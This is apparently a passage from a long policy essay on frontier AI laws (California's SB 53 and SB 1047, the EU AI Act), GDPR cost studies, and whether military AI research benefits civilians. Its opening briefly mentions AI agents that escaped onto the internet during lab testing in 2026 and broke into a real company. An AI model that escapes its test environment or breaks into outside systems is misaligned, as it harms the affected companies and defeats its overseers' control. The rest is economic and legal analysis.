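The Act also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. Agents that escape onto the internet and break into a real company are acting in the real world, but legislators had planned trials in mind.

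The Commission could avoid this question by making a different argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk, so they must assess the risks from developing them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to do so. This argument seems more promising because the duty applies to products already on the market. The Commission would still have to persuade a court that a risk from testing one model counts as a risk from developing another.

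Legislators in both places exempted research from the rules, and the 2026 break-ins happened during research. Extending the laws to internal testing would close this gap but make them more expensive, because companies' tests far outnumber their model releases.

### The bill Newsom vetoed, and bans

SB 1047 would have required more than SB 53 does. Besides the shutdown requirement, it would have mandated an outside audit every year from 2026, according to Legal Dive. For the cheapest model the bill covered, Legal Dive puts the largest fine at about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

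Supporters of SB 1047 thought it was mild. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. Opponents worried more about liability, because a developer cannot know in advance what a court will consider reasonable care.

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove as dangerous (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold makes more sense in a law that mainly gathers information, and SB 53 has officials review its definitions every year.

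People lose far more from a pause or a ban than from any of these duties. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. A pause deprives people of whatever they would have gained from the models nobody built, such as the service that customers lose in Gan's scenario, and the loss grows with the technology's value. Castro's complaint that rules delay better medicine is a serious objection to the Sanders-Casar bill but a weak one to a law that requires a company to publish its safety plan.

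### What Europe's privacy law cost

The best evidence on the cost of technology rules comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations handle Europeans' personal data since May 2018. Economists could compare Europe with the United States before and after the GDPR because it took effect on a single day and did not apply to most American companies' domestic business.

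In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American start-ups. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals for European start-ups fell by 17.6 per cent relative to American ones, and the money raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 per cent. These are large effects, but they cover only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would behave. The comparison also exaggerates the total loss if some investors moved their money to America, because the same money then counts as both a fall in Europe and a rise in the United States.

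*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of them left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps that disappear have few users, so the economists also used a model of the market to estimate what consumers lost. They put the long-run loss at about a third of the benefit people get from apps. They reason that nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer hits. The estimate leaves out whatever people gained in privacy.

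A third study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. European companies cut the data they stored by 26 per cent and their processing by 15 per cent, compared with similar American ones. Companies would make the same cuts if data became about 20 per cent more expensive. Some of this reduction was intended, because the law bars organisations from keeping personal data they don't need.

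There is also evidence for Cochrane's worry about incumbents. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent.

### How far the results apply to AI

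These studies give good reason to expect harm from a broad law that applies to small firms, but they are a poor guide to the effects of the frontier laws. The GDPR applies even to a two-person company whose app records email addresses, and such a company may find it cheaper to close than to hire a lawyer. The same company would be far too small for SB 53's main duties to apply. Investors might still put less money into start-ups that hope to become large developers, but that effect should be much smaller.

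The high-risk part of the AI Act is more like the GDPR, since it reaches ordinary businesses that use AI to choose employees or borrowers. The best-known cost estimates are for this part, and they differ widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an AI system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checks. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, the Center for Data Innovation replied that year that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent.

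Researchers who worked on the Commission's study objected that its highest figures applied only to high-risk systems, and only at firms that took none of the required precautions already. The Center's total depended on applying the cost more widely. Both estimates were forecasts about the first draft, which had no duties for general-purpose models, so neither measures the cost of what OpenAI or Anthropic now has to do.

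In November 2025 the Commission estimated that simplifying its digital laws would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package covered privacy, cybersecurity and data-sharing rules as well as AI, so the total can't be used as an estimate of savings from changes to the AI rules alone.

It is too early for studies of the frontier laws like those of the GDPR, but the statutes give some indication of the cost. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 lets them meet its publication requirements through the safety reports they issue with new models. For these companies, the added cost is that of doing whatever the law requires beyond what they already did. OpenAI said in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* that it would comply with the act and that the act's goal matched its own mission.

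If a developer needed twenty more people to comply, at $300,000 each, it would spend an extra $6 million a year. That is 1.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.06 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. The staffing figure is hypothetical, but the real one would have to be many times higher before the cost could noticeably slow the largest companies. The smaller company would still spend twenty times as much relative to its revenue, so a weaker form of Cochrane's point holds.

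Besides paying for staff, a company may delay a product in Europe while lawyers decide whether it complies. Apple did this in 2024, when it held back AI features for the iPhone and cited the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Compliance budgets don't include the loss to European customers who have to wait.

### The argument in Washington

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit the state laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he objected to "50 discordant" state standards and directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Trump could not repeal state laws himself, and by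 March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The frontier laws conflict very little, though. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet both California's and New York's deadlines. Both states also let officials accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own, so Congress could create a single national reporting duty without first abolishing the state rules.

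Trump's statements on AI softened somewhat during the autumn. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November, Reuters was quoting him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He no longer dismissed the danger, but he still opposed costly rules and did not explain which guardrails he would accept.

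Proposals in Congress range from very light to very strict. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hold back their AI products. The same month, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them, or pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day. SB 53 allows at most $1 million for an entire violation. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence.

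## The case that military AI research benefits civilians

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to stop a line of research because of what it may produce. In a 2018 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Joshua New accused opponents of autonomous weapons of unintentionally doing much the same. The five-paragraph article contains most of the arguments that defenders of military AI research rely on.

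### *Slaughterbots* and the shared parts

New began with *Slaughterbots*, a short film of November 2017 in which tiny armed drones carry out assassinations and terrorist attacks. He called it "disingenuous propaganda" and wrote that it was published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In fact, Stuart Russell released the film with the Future of Life Institute, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), an announcement by his research centre at Berkeley. The institute had commissioned it, according to *Viral Short*, the director Stewart Sugg's page about the film. The campaign hosted the event at the United Nations in Geneva where Russell presented it. The correction helps New's case a little, because some of the people who warned about runaway AI were also behind the film.

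New was aware that the campaign did not seek to end military AI. In *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, Cussins (2017) quoted Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who said the campaign was "not trying to stifle innovation" and did not want to ban autonomous systems in civilian or military life. Sharkey wanted people to keep control over choosing targets and using force.

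New answered that the issue is "not nearly so clean cut", because self-driving cars and military drones share so much software. If fear of the drones makes enough legislators and companies wary of that software, the cars will be delayed too.

The technical half of this argument is sound, because teaching software to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post is also progress towards software that finds a person to shoot. The other half is a prediction about how people react, and New supported it with one case.

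### Google and Project Maven

Google signed its 18-month contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, in September 2017. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following March, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

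Six days later Google published a set of principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons. It said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) acknowledged that her division would no longer pursue some government contracts. That October Google dropped out of bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

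So protest changed what one company would do for the Pentagon, but it is less clear that it slowed any research. In ITIF's 2021 podcast interview *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan*, the retired general who had led Maven said that the project already had four start-ups under contract before Google joined, and that the Google engineers who worked on it "were not the ones protesting". Maven continued without Google. The engineers who left the project were presumably free to improve computer vision for Google's civilian products, which is the research New wanted to protect.

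Google later changed its position and, in April 2026, announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently, stopped work the next day and resigned in October. New feared that hostility to weapons would deprive civilians of useful research, but here Google lost someone with civilian research experience because of a military contract, though one resignation is a small loss.

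### The programmes New expected to pay off

New's better evidence is the DARPA programmes he listed. If the research succeeded, its results would be as useful to a hospital as to an army.

The $75 million Explainable AI programme addressed a problem that any user of machine learning may face. The most accurate programs are often the hardest to interpret, so a doctor may get a diagnosis without a reason for it. DARPA wanted to make programs explainable without making them less accurate. New thought this would help doctors and judges and ease worries about hidden bias.

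DARPA had civilian users in mind from the start. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha named transport, medicine and finance alongside defence as fields that needed explainable AI. In its 2016 call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, the agency planned to finish with a software library that could move into "defense or commercial applications". It set researchers two test problems, which were to explain how a program classifies events in a mixture of media and to explain the decisions of an autonomous system on simulated missions. A company with a fleet of delivery robots would want the same explanations as those in the second problem.

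In October 2018, DARPA announced Machine Common Sense, a program to tackle a problem that researchers had failed to solve since the early days of AI. New quoted Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute calling common sense the "holy grail of AI for 35 years or more". DARPA's *Teaching Machines Common Sense Reasoning* (2018) described two approaches, and little in either is specific to war. One group would build models that learn about objects, places and the intentions of others from experience, as infants do, and test them against the milestones that developmental psychologists have found in children. The other would build a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web and test it on a benchmark from Etzioni's institute.

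Both programmes belonged to the AI Next campaign. DARPA (2018) announced this as more than $2 billion "in new and existing programs", so New's "$2 billion initiative" was partly spending on programmes that already existed. The agency's director described it as a five-year plan that covered all of DARPA's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. The campaign's budget therefore averaged about $400 million a year. Some of the work concerned the Pentagon's own administration, such as vetting people for security clearances within a week.

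New also mentioned programmes to discover molecules for new medicines and to monitor people's health through their smartphones. All of this was a forecast in 2018, but he had grounds for it, since DARPA said its earlier AI funding had led to self-driving cars, personal assistants and near-natural artificial limbs. However, DARPA is not a neutral judge of its own record, and "led to" could mean anything from paying for the first prototype to making a minor contribution.

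### Why the money goes through the Pentagon

In 2015, three years before New's article, ITIF opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, mainly for military reasons. Atkinson argued, in passages that Gizmodo Australia reproduced, that robots would spare soldiers' lives. He thought autonomous weapons might engage "only known enemy combatants", which could reduce civilian deaths. Gizmodo's writer doubted that the machines could tell combatants from civilians, and expected enemies to build their own. Atkinson mentioned civilian technology only at the end, when he wrote, without explaining how, that the campaign for a ban worked against "building innovations that will improve human lives".

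James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute argued in The Week in 2017 that Congress funds science more readily when the money goes through the Pentagon. He was writing after 100 AI and robotics researchers had asked the United Nations to ban or limit autonomous weapons.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who signed the letter, feared the opposite, that weapons would "hurt the further development of AI's good applications". Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, likewise warned that autonomous weapons endanger the free exchange of ideas among researchers.

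### How defence money can reach civilians

Defence spending can help people outside the military in several ways, and they do not all apply to the same kinds of spending.

When DARPA pays a university laboratory for a better way to train a model, the researchers usually publish the method in a journal or at a conference, and companies with no part in the grant can use it. But the sponsor has to allow publication, and not every sponsor cares about it. In ITIF's 2020 podcast interview *The Case for Killer Robots, With Robert Marks*, Marks, a Baylor University engineer who has done research for the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, recalled a general who visited in search of new technology and said, "I don't want to see your papers." Engineers on a classified contract like Google's can publish little or nothing.

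Research funding also trains people, who take their skills to other employers. Many founders of computer companies got their first hands-on experience as graduate students on federally funded projects, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Ordinary military training seems to do much less. ITIF's *Beyond Demand* reports that the economist Ben Bernanke, citing earlier research, dismissed the idea that military service teaches skills that help much in civilian careers.

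A military can buy a product before anyone else would pay for it. Atkinson told Marks that Intel at first sold most of its semiconductors to the Air Force for guided missiles. He seems to have named the wrong company, since Intel was not founded until 1968, but in the early 1960s the main customers for integrated circuits were the Air Force, for its Minuteman missile, and NASA, for its Apollo programme. The average price of a circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to under $3 in 1968, by which time private buyers bought more than half.

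Prices fall this way partly because manufacturers get better with practice. If the cost of a part drops by a fifth each time total output doubles, a part that costs $100 at first will cost about $11 after ten doublings, or about a thousand units. A government that buys the first thousand makes the part affordable for later buyers. But a civilian agency can play this role too, as NASA did.

ITIF's *Guns and Butter* (2014) cites a study in which a dollar of defence sales produced twice as many patents as a dollar of civilian sales, though a patent may never benefit the public.

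Software is different because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make, so an early military customer mainly gives an AI start-up income. When ITIF asked Shanahan how much military investment helps AI innovation overall, he recalled negotiating with a start-up that would have had reason to take Chinese money if the Pentagon had not paid within the quarter. Maven signed contracts with such companies in time. This may well have helped American industry, but Shanahan did not say what civilians got from it.

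The military also builds infrastructure that civilians can use, most famously ARPANET and GPS. Other military infrastructure stays inside the Pentagon. Maven's staff drove pickup trucks to collect tapes of drone video, and built a system for managing the data. Shanahan said their procedures later helped the rest of the Defense Department, but he mentioned no civilian users.

DARPA can also fund research that is likely to fail. AI Next included a series of "high-risk, high payoff projects", each of which gave researchers 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible. A company will seldom pay for an idea that will probably fail and that rivals could copy if it worked. Atkinson told Marks he worried that shutting defence agencies out of AI would slow the "more radical innovation that universities tend to engage in". Marks did not share this concern. He thought universities wasted much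 of their AI money on producing papers, and said that as a presidential adviser he would "stay away from the university" and fund people with a record of innovation.

Most of these benefits do not require military funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, also supports students and funds uncertain ideas. According to the National Research Council, federal funding as a whole paid for the vast majority of university research in computing. The Pentagon's main advantages are the size of its orders and, if Pethokoukis is right, its standing with Congress.

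### ARPANET

In the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) wanted the university researchers it funded to be able to share computers, which were scarce and expensive. It paid for ARPANET, a packet-switching network that broke each message into small labelled blocks, sent them separately and reassembled them on arrival. The first message travelled between two laboratories in California in October 1969.

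The agency then funded Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn's work in the 1970s on common rules that let separate networks exchange data. The military wanted to connect radio and satellite networks to ARPANET, which switched to the rules in January 1983. The internet is still based on these rules. DARPA also paid programmers at Berkeley to build them into Unix, an operating system that many universities used, which helped the rules spread.

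Civilians developed most of what people now use online. The NSF built a larger academic network in the mid-1980s, and the Pentagon closed ARPANET in 1990. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. In 1993 programmers at an NSF-supported centre in Illinois released Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. Private companies took over from the NSF's network in 1995, about 25 years after the first ARPANET message.

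The idea of packet switching did not depend on the Pentagon. Donald Davies thought of it independently in the mid-1960s at a civilian government laboratory in Britain and built a small network there, but he never got the money for a national one. The French government paid for a civilian network called CYCLADES, which influenced Cerf and Kahn, but cut its funding in the late 1970s. The American military kept paying. This is good evidence for the value of patient funding, and it fits Pethokoukis's view that money for defence is easier to get.

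### GPS

GPS was a weapons project from the beginning. The Pentagon combined rival Air Force and Navy plans in 1973, and the programme's first director, Bradford Parkinson, wanted to be able to put five bombs in the same hole and to build a cheap receiver. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time from an atomic clock. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time the signal took to arrive. It needs three satellites to fix its position, and a fourth to correct the error in its own, much cheaper clock.

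The U.S. military paid to develop and launch the GPS satellites. The first went up in 1978, and the full system was ready in 1995. Its designers had included a less precise signal that anyone could receive. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilians could use the system for free once it was complete.

Surveyors were using GPS signals in the 1980s, and firms such as Trimble and Magellan made receivers small enough to carry. American forces had too few military receivers for the Gulf War of 1991, so they bought thousands of civilian ones. But until May 2000 the Pentagon normally degraded the civilian signal on purpose, so that it was accurate only to about 100 metres. Civilians did not get the accuracy that drivers now expect until that practice ended, 27 years after the programme began.

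The claim that civilian money would have done as well is harder to defend for GPS than for ARPANET. A private company would have struggled to charge for a signal that any receiver can pick up. A civilian government could have built the system, as the European Union later did with Galileo, but Galileo did not begin its first services until December 2016. The same technology also served both weapons and civilian users, so a campaign that had stopped all work on precision bombing in 1973 might have stopped GPS too. ARPANET would probably have survived because it was not part of a weapon.

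New's remaining precedent, the smartphone, is looser. Private companies designed it, and defence agencies paid for some of the technology inside it, including GPS.

What happened in these two cases may not happen again with AI. Mowery (2010) pointed out in *Military R&D and Innovation* that the ways military activity influences innovation have changed significantly over time. The economist Vernon Ruttan thought defence purchases were unlikely to become an important source of revolutionary technologies again without a major war. Shanahan himself called AI "a commercial technology first and foremost".

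### Three claims that sound like one

People who defend military AI research often move between three statements:

1. Defence research has benefited civilians.
2. It benefits civilians more than the same money would if a government spent it on civilian research.
3. Opposing military uses of AI reduces the benefit to civilians.

ARPANET and GPS show that defence research has benefited civilians, but not that it is better value than civilian research, because no civilian agency ran the same projects with the same money. ITIF itself acknowledged in *Beyond Demand* that military research is not the most effective way to generate benefits across the economy, although it called those benefits vital.

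Pethokoukis can accept that civilian research is better value and still defend the Pentagon's research budget. In an invented example, $1 billion of defence research brings civilians benefits worth $1.5 billion, while the same sum spent on civilian research brings them $2 billion. If Congress moved the whole amount to civilian research, civilians would gain another $500 million. If it moved only half and spent the rest on warships, they would get $1 billion, which is $500 million less than before. Congress would have to move more than three-quarters of the money for civilians to gain. The example leaves out what the research is worth to the military.

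New's argument depends on the claim about opposition, which the history of ARPANET and GPS cannot establish. He would have to show that protest reduces funding or drives researchers away, that nobody else does the work instead, and that the lost work would have reached civilians. Maven shows only that one company withdrew from one contract. DARPA announced AI Next three months later, so the protest had not deterred the agency from pursuing AI.

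New could reply that he was warning about the future, since he wrote that AI research would suffer if policymakers "succumb to baseless fears". Research could suffer if legislators cut funding for work on vision or navigation because it might end up in a weapon, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had not asked for such cuts.

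## What economists have measured about defence research

ARPANET and GPS came out of a defence research budget that also paid for many forgotten projects. Economists have tried to measure what such budgets achieve on average, asking whether defence research leads companies to do more research of their own and whether it makes the economy more productive. Some of their results seem to contradict one another, mostly because the studies measured different things over different periods.

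Governments don't hand out research money at random, which makes its effect hard to isolate. If officials favour industries that are already thriving, the money will seem to work even if it does nothing, and if they favour struggling industries, it will seem to fail even if it helps. Economists therefore look for changes in defence research spending that had nothing to do with an industry's prospects, such as those after a war or a terrorist attack, and see what happened to the companies that received the money.

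### Whether public money displaces private research

Suppose the Pentagon pays a company to develop a better radar. The company may have planned to pay for the work itself, or may take engineers off a commercial project to do it. Economists call this crowding out. But the company might also use the laboratory it built for the radar work to develop commercial products it could not otherwise have afforded. If it spends more of its own money on research as a result, the public money has crowded in private research.

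Frank Lichtenberg, an economist at Columbia University, argued in the 1980s that earlier researchers had been too quick to conclude that federal contracts led companies to spend more on their own research, an effect called crowding in. Companies with large contracts spent more, but they might have done so anyway. When Lichtenberg allowed for lasting differences between companies, the positive relationship disappeared or turned negative. He also found that the way the government awarded contracts affected this spending, because companies used their own money to compete for design contracts. His method accounted for permanent differences between companies, but not for the possibility that officials gave contracts to companies whose fortunes were changing.

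The most thorough later study reached the opposite conclusion. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used records from 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1987 to 2009. It also followed about 12,500 French companies from 1980 to 2015.

To isolate the effect of defence money, the economists predicted how much each industry would receive by multiplying a country's annual defence research budget by the share that kind of industry usually gets. The total budget depends largely on wars, threats and elections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the American defence research budget rose for reasons that had nothing to do with the commercial prospects of aircraft makers. Aerospace depends heavily on defence money and textiles hardly at all, so the increase should have affected aerospace much more.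 If private research then rises most in the industries where predicted defence money rises most, the public money probably caused the increase.

In the preferred estimate, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies there to spend 5.2 per cent more of their own money on research the next year, an elasticity of 0.518. For individual French companies, the elasticity was only 0.119. The industry figure may be higher because it also includes how rivals respond to a company's public funding.

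### What an extra $1 billion would do

An elasticity has to be converted into money before anyone can judge whether the effect is large. In 2002, the American aerospace products industry received $4,306 million of public research money and spent $5,349 million of its own. An extra $1 billion would have been a rise of about 23 per cent in public funding. Multiplying by 0.518 gives a 12 per cent rise in private research, or about $640 million:

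0.518 × ($5,349 million ÷ $4,306 million) × $1 billion ≈ $640 million

(This shortcut is a little generous for such a large change. Compounding the percentages gives about $610 million.)

So total research rises by about $1.6 billion. But that figure depends heavily on the ratio of private to public money, even if the elasticity stays the same.

| Where the public money goes | Extra private research for each extra $1 or €1 |
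|---|---|
| American aerospace products, 2002 | $0.64 |
| French companies, at average spending | €0.85 |
| OECD industries, at average spending | $6 |

The $6 figure is the most likely to mislead, because it describes an industry in which companies already spend almost $12 on research for every public dollar, so even a small percentage rise in private research is a lot of money. Defence research goes disproportionately to aerospace, where the ratio is close to one to one. ITIF, citing the first draft of the paper and its lower elasticity of 0.43, reported in 2019 that $70 billion of American defence research in 2004 had led companies to spend another $71 billion, or about one dollar for each public dollar. Moretti and colleagues published the final version in a journal in 2025.

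These sums measure research spending, which can include a company's own money spent on developing weapons. After 2001, aircraft makers may have expected the Pentagon to buy more planes and invested in designing them, even without a research grant. Moretti and colleagues checked whether military purchases and wages, leaving out research, also predicted private research, and found that they did not. This makes it less likely that expected orders explain the whole result, but it does not show that the additional research was civilian, since the companies Lichtenberg studied were spending private money to win military contracts.

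The extra research in one industry may also reduce research in another. If aerospace companies hire engineers away from car makers, aerospace research rises, but the country may not gain much. Moretti and his co-authors found that when public funding rose, research jobs increased and research salaries rose only slightly, which suggests that the money did more than raise pay. But they thought some of the new staff might have come from other industries or countries. Their more reliable method, based on predicted defence budgets, gave estimates for jobs in the OECD data that were too imprecise to be conclusive.

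Some of the benefit also goes abroad. When one country's government paid for more research in an industry, companies in the same industry in similar countries tended to do more research too. Joshua New's claim that civilians benefit doesn't depend on their nationality, though American legislators who have to approve the budget may care whether the benefit goes to Americans.

### From research to productivity

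Economists usually measure the benefits of research to a whole economy by total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and equipment. It rises when someone finds a better way to make things.

Moretti and his co-authors found a small positive effect. American defence research spending rose from 0.45 to 0.60 per cent of GDP between 2001 and 2004, and they calculated that this raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. If the extra spending continued for thirty years and added the same gain each year, output would end up about 0.15 per cent higher, and the yearly gain would then match the yearly cost to the government for the first time.

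That calculation leaves out the value of the weapons and the civilian gains in other industries and abroad. Moretti and his colleagues think they have underestimated the long-run effect, but their result still does not support the claim that defence research pays for itself quickly. They also had to assume that a public dollar adds as much to knowledge as a private one, because they could not estimate the two separately from their data.

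In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) studied 125 years of quarterly American data. They used a statistical model in which each quarter's figures depend on the previous fifteen years to trace what followed unexpected changes in spending. Military spending raised output and productivity for many years, which they attribute to military build-ups shifting public spending towards research. In an earlier draft (2022), they reported that military spending reduced private investment for about four years before increasing it.

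This is weaker support for the Pentagon than it first appears. Antolin-Diaz and Surico also found that public research spending stimulated the economy when it had no connection with war, so their study is better evidence for research than for the military. They did not estimate separate effects for defence and civilian research. Their 125 years of data also include only a few very large military build-ups, which came with rationing, conscription and other upheavals whose effects are hard to separate from those of research.

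### Defence and civilian research side by side

Judging whether defence or civilian research is better value requires estimating both by the same method, which Moretti and his colleagues said they had not done. The closest they came was a rough comparison of direct grants with tax credits. They calculated that the $11.3 billion the United States spends on its federal research tax credit raises research spending by $14.2 billion, and would raise it by $30.7 billion if the government gave the money out as grants. This supports using grants, but it doesn't favour defence research, because civilian agencies can give grants too.

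*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) makes the comparison directly. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of a single programme may not be typical of government research. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore examined how the productivity of all American business changed after Congress changed the research budgets of five large agencies: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research.

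Fieldhouse and Mertens identified 257 large changes in federal research budgets between 1947 and 2019, and read presidents' speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money the NIH received in the 2009 stimulus package. Most of the rest had other aims, such as catching up with Soviet missiles, landing on the Moon or curing cancer. They then tracked productivity for fifteen years after each change, allowing for earlier trends that might have predicted it. They dated each change from when Congress provided the money, because companies may start preparing long before an agency spends it.

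When civilian research funding increased, productivity changed little for several years and then clearly rose. An increase in civilian funding large enough to add 1 per cent to the government's stock of research raised productivity by about 0.2 per cent by the end of the fifteen years. Patents and doctorates in science and engineering increased first, as one would expect if the research caused the rise in productivity.

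Part of that rise came from roads, schools and other public works that states and cities built over the same years. After removing their effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that civilian research returns 140 to 210 per cent a year. An extra $1 of research knowledge therefore adds between $1.40 and $2.10 to the economy each year, though the knowledge loses about 16 per cent of its value annually as it goes out of date. If future gains are discounted at 7 per cent a year, their preferred estimate implies that $1 billion of civilian research is eventually worth about $7.4 billion in extra GDP.

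They found no such pattern for defence research. In their main calculation, productivity was higher between two and eight years after an increase in defence research, but the gain then faded and may have reversed. With fewer statistical controls, even the early gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

ITIF deserves credit for reporting an earlier version of this finding in 2024, since it is awkward for an institute that defends military research. ITIF wrote that defence research had an "insignificant impact" on productivity. Economists call a result insignificant when the data cannot rule out an effect of zero. These data cannot rule out a wide range of other effects either, so the phrase does not mean that the effect was close to zero, though readers could easily take it that way.

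| | Best estimate | Range the data cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian research | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Defence research | −0.07 | −0.27 to 0.40 |

The figures are the percentage change in productivity when research of each kind adds 1 per cent to the government's total research stock. They come from a version of the calculation that uses both kinds of budget change at once. On this evidence, defence research might harm productivity, or it might do far more good than civilian research. Across all versions, the best estimates ranged from −0.13 to 0.20 for defence research and from 0.09 to 0.12 for civilian research. Fieldhouse and Mertens concluded that they could not tell whether defence research raised or lowered productivity.

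There is good evidence that civilian research brings economic returns, but no comparable evidence for defence research. An extra dollar would therefore probably do more for the civilian economy if it were spent on civilian research. However, economists have not shown that defence research is worthless.

### Why the studies disagree

Moretti and his colleagues looked at private research one year after the public money arrived, while Fieldhouse and Mertens followed it for fifteen years. Their results are similar over the first few years. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each dollar added to the stock of public defence research raised the stock of private research by as much as 85 cents after about five years, compared with a peak of 20 cents for public civilian research.

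But later in the fifteen years, private research fell below where it would otherwise have been, by up to 88 cents for each defence dollar. This drop would not show up in a study that covered only the first year. The reversal may have happened because defence budgets fell back and companies no longer needed the staff.

Increases in defence research also usually coincided with other spending increases. Each dollar added to the stock of defence research was followed by up to 93 cents of additional civilian government research. Alarm about Soviet technology, for instance, led to more funding for both missiles and NASA. Purchases of military equipment also rose. It is therefore hard to tell which kind of spending caused a later change in productivity, which is one reason the defence estimates are so imprecise.

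Fieldhouse and Mertens saw little sign that increases in defence research took money from civilian agencies, which should have happened if Congress had treated the two kinds of research as alternatives. This helps James Pethokoukis's argument that money for defence research is easier to get. A legislator who cuts defence research therefore cannot assume that civilian research will get the money. Nobody has a good estimate of what defence research is worth to civilians, so nobody can say how much of the money would have to go to civilian research for them to gain.

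Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that the benefits of defence research may take longer than fifteen years to arrive. GPS took longer than that to complete, and most people had never used the internet when ARPANET was fifteen years old. A longer delay could explain their result, but defenders of the research could offer the same explanation even if the benefits never came.

### Secrecy, weapons development and who picks the project

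Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that defence research might do less for civilians because much of it is secret, and companies cannot build on discoveries they have not heard of. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing secret projects with published ones.

They also found that when Congress increased civilian research budgets, up to 32 cents of each extra dollar went to basic research, whose results many industries may be able to use. When it increased defence budgets, up to 66 cents went to development, which often means getting one particular weapon to work. Fixing a problem in a fighter's landing gear, for example, may be essential but of no use to anyone else, even if the work isn't secret.

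There is some reason to think this matters more than secrecy. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) describes the vast majority of American defence research as applied and unclassified. If this description is right, formal secrecy cannot account for most of the difference. But unclassified work may remain inside the company that did it, because the company has no reason to explain its methods to competitors.

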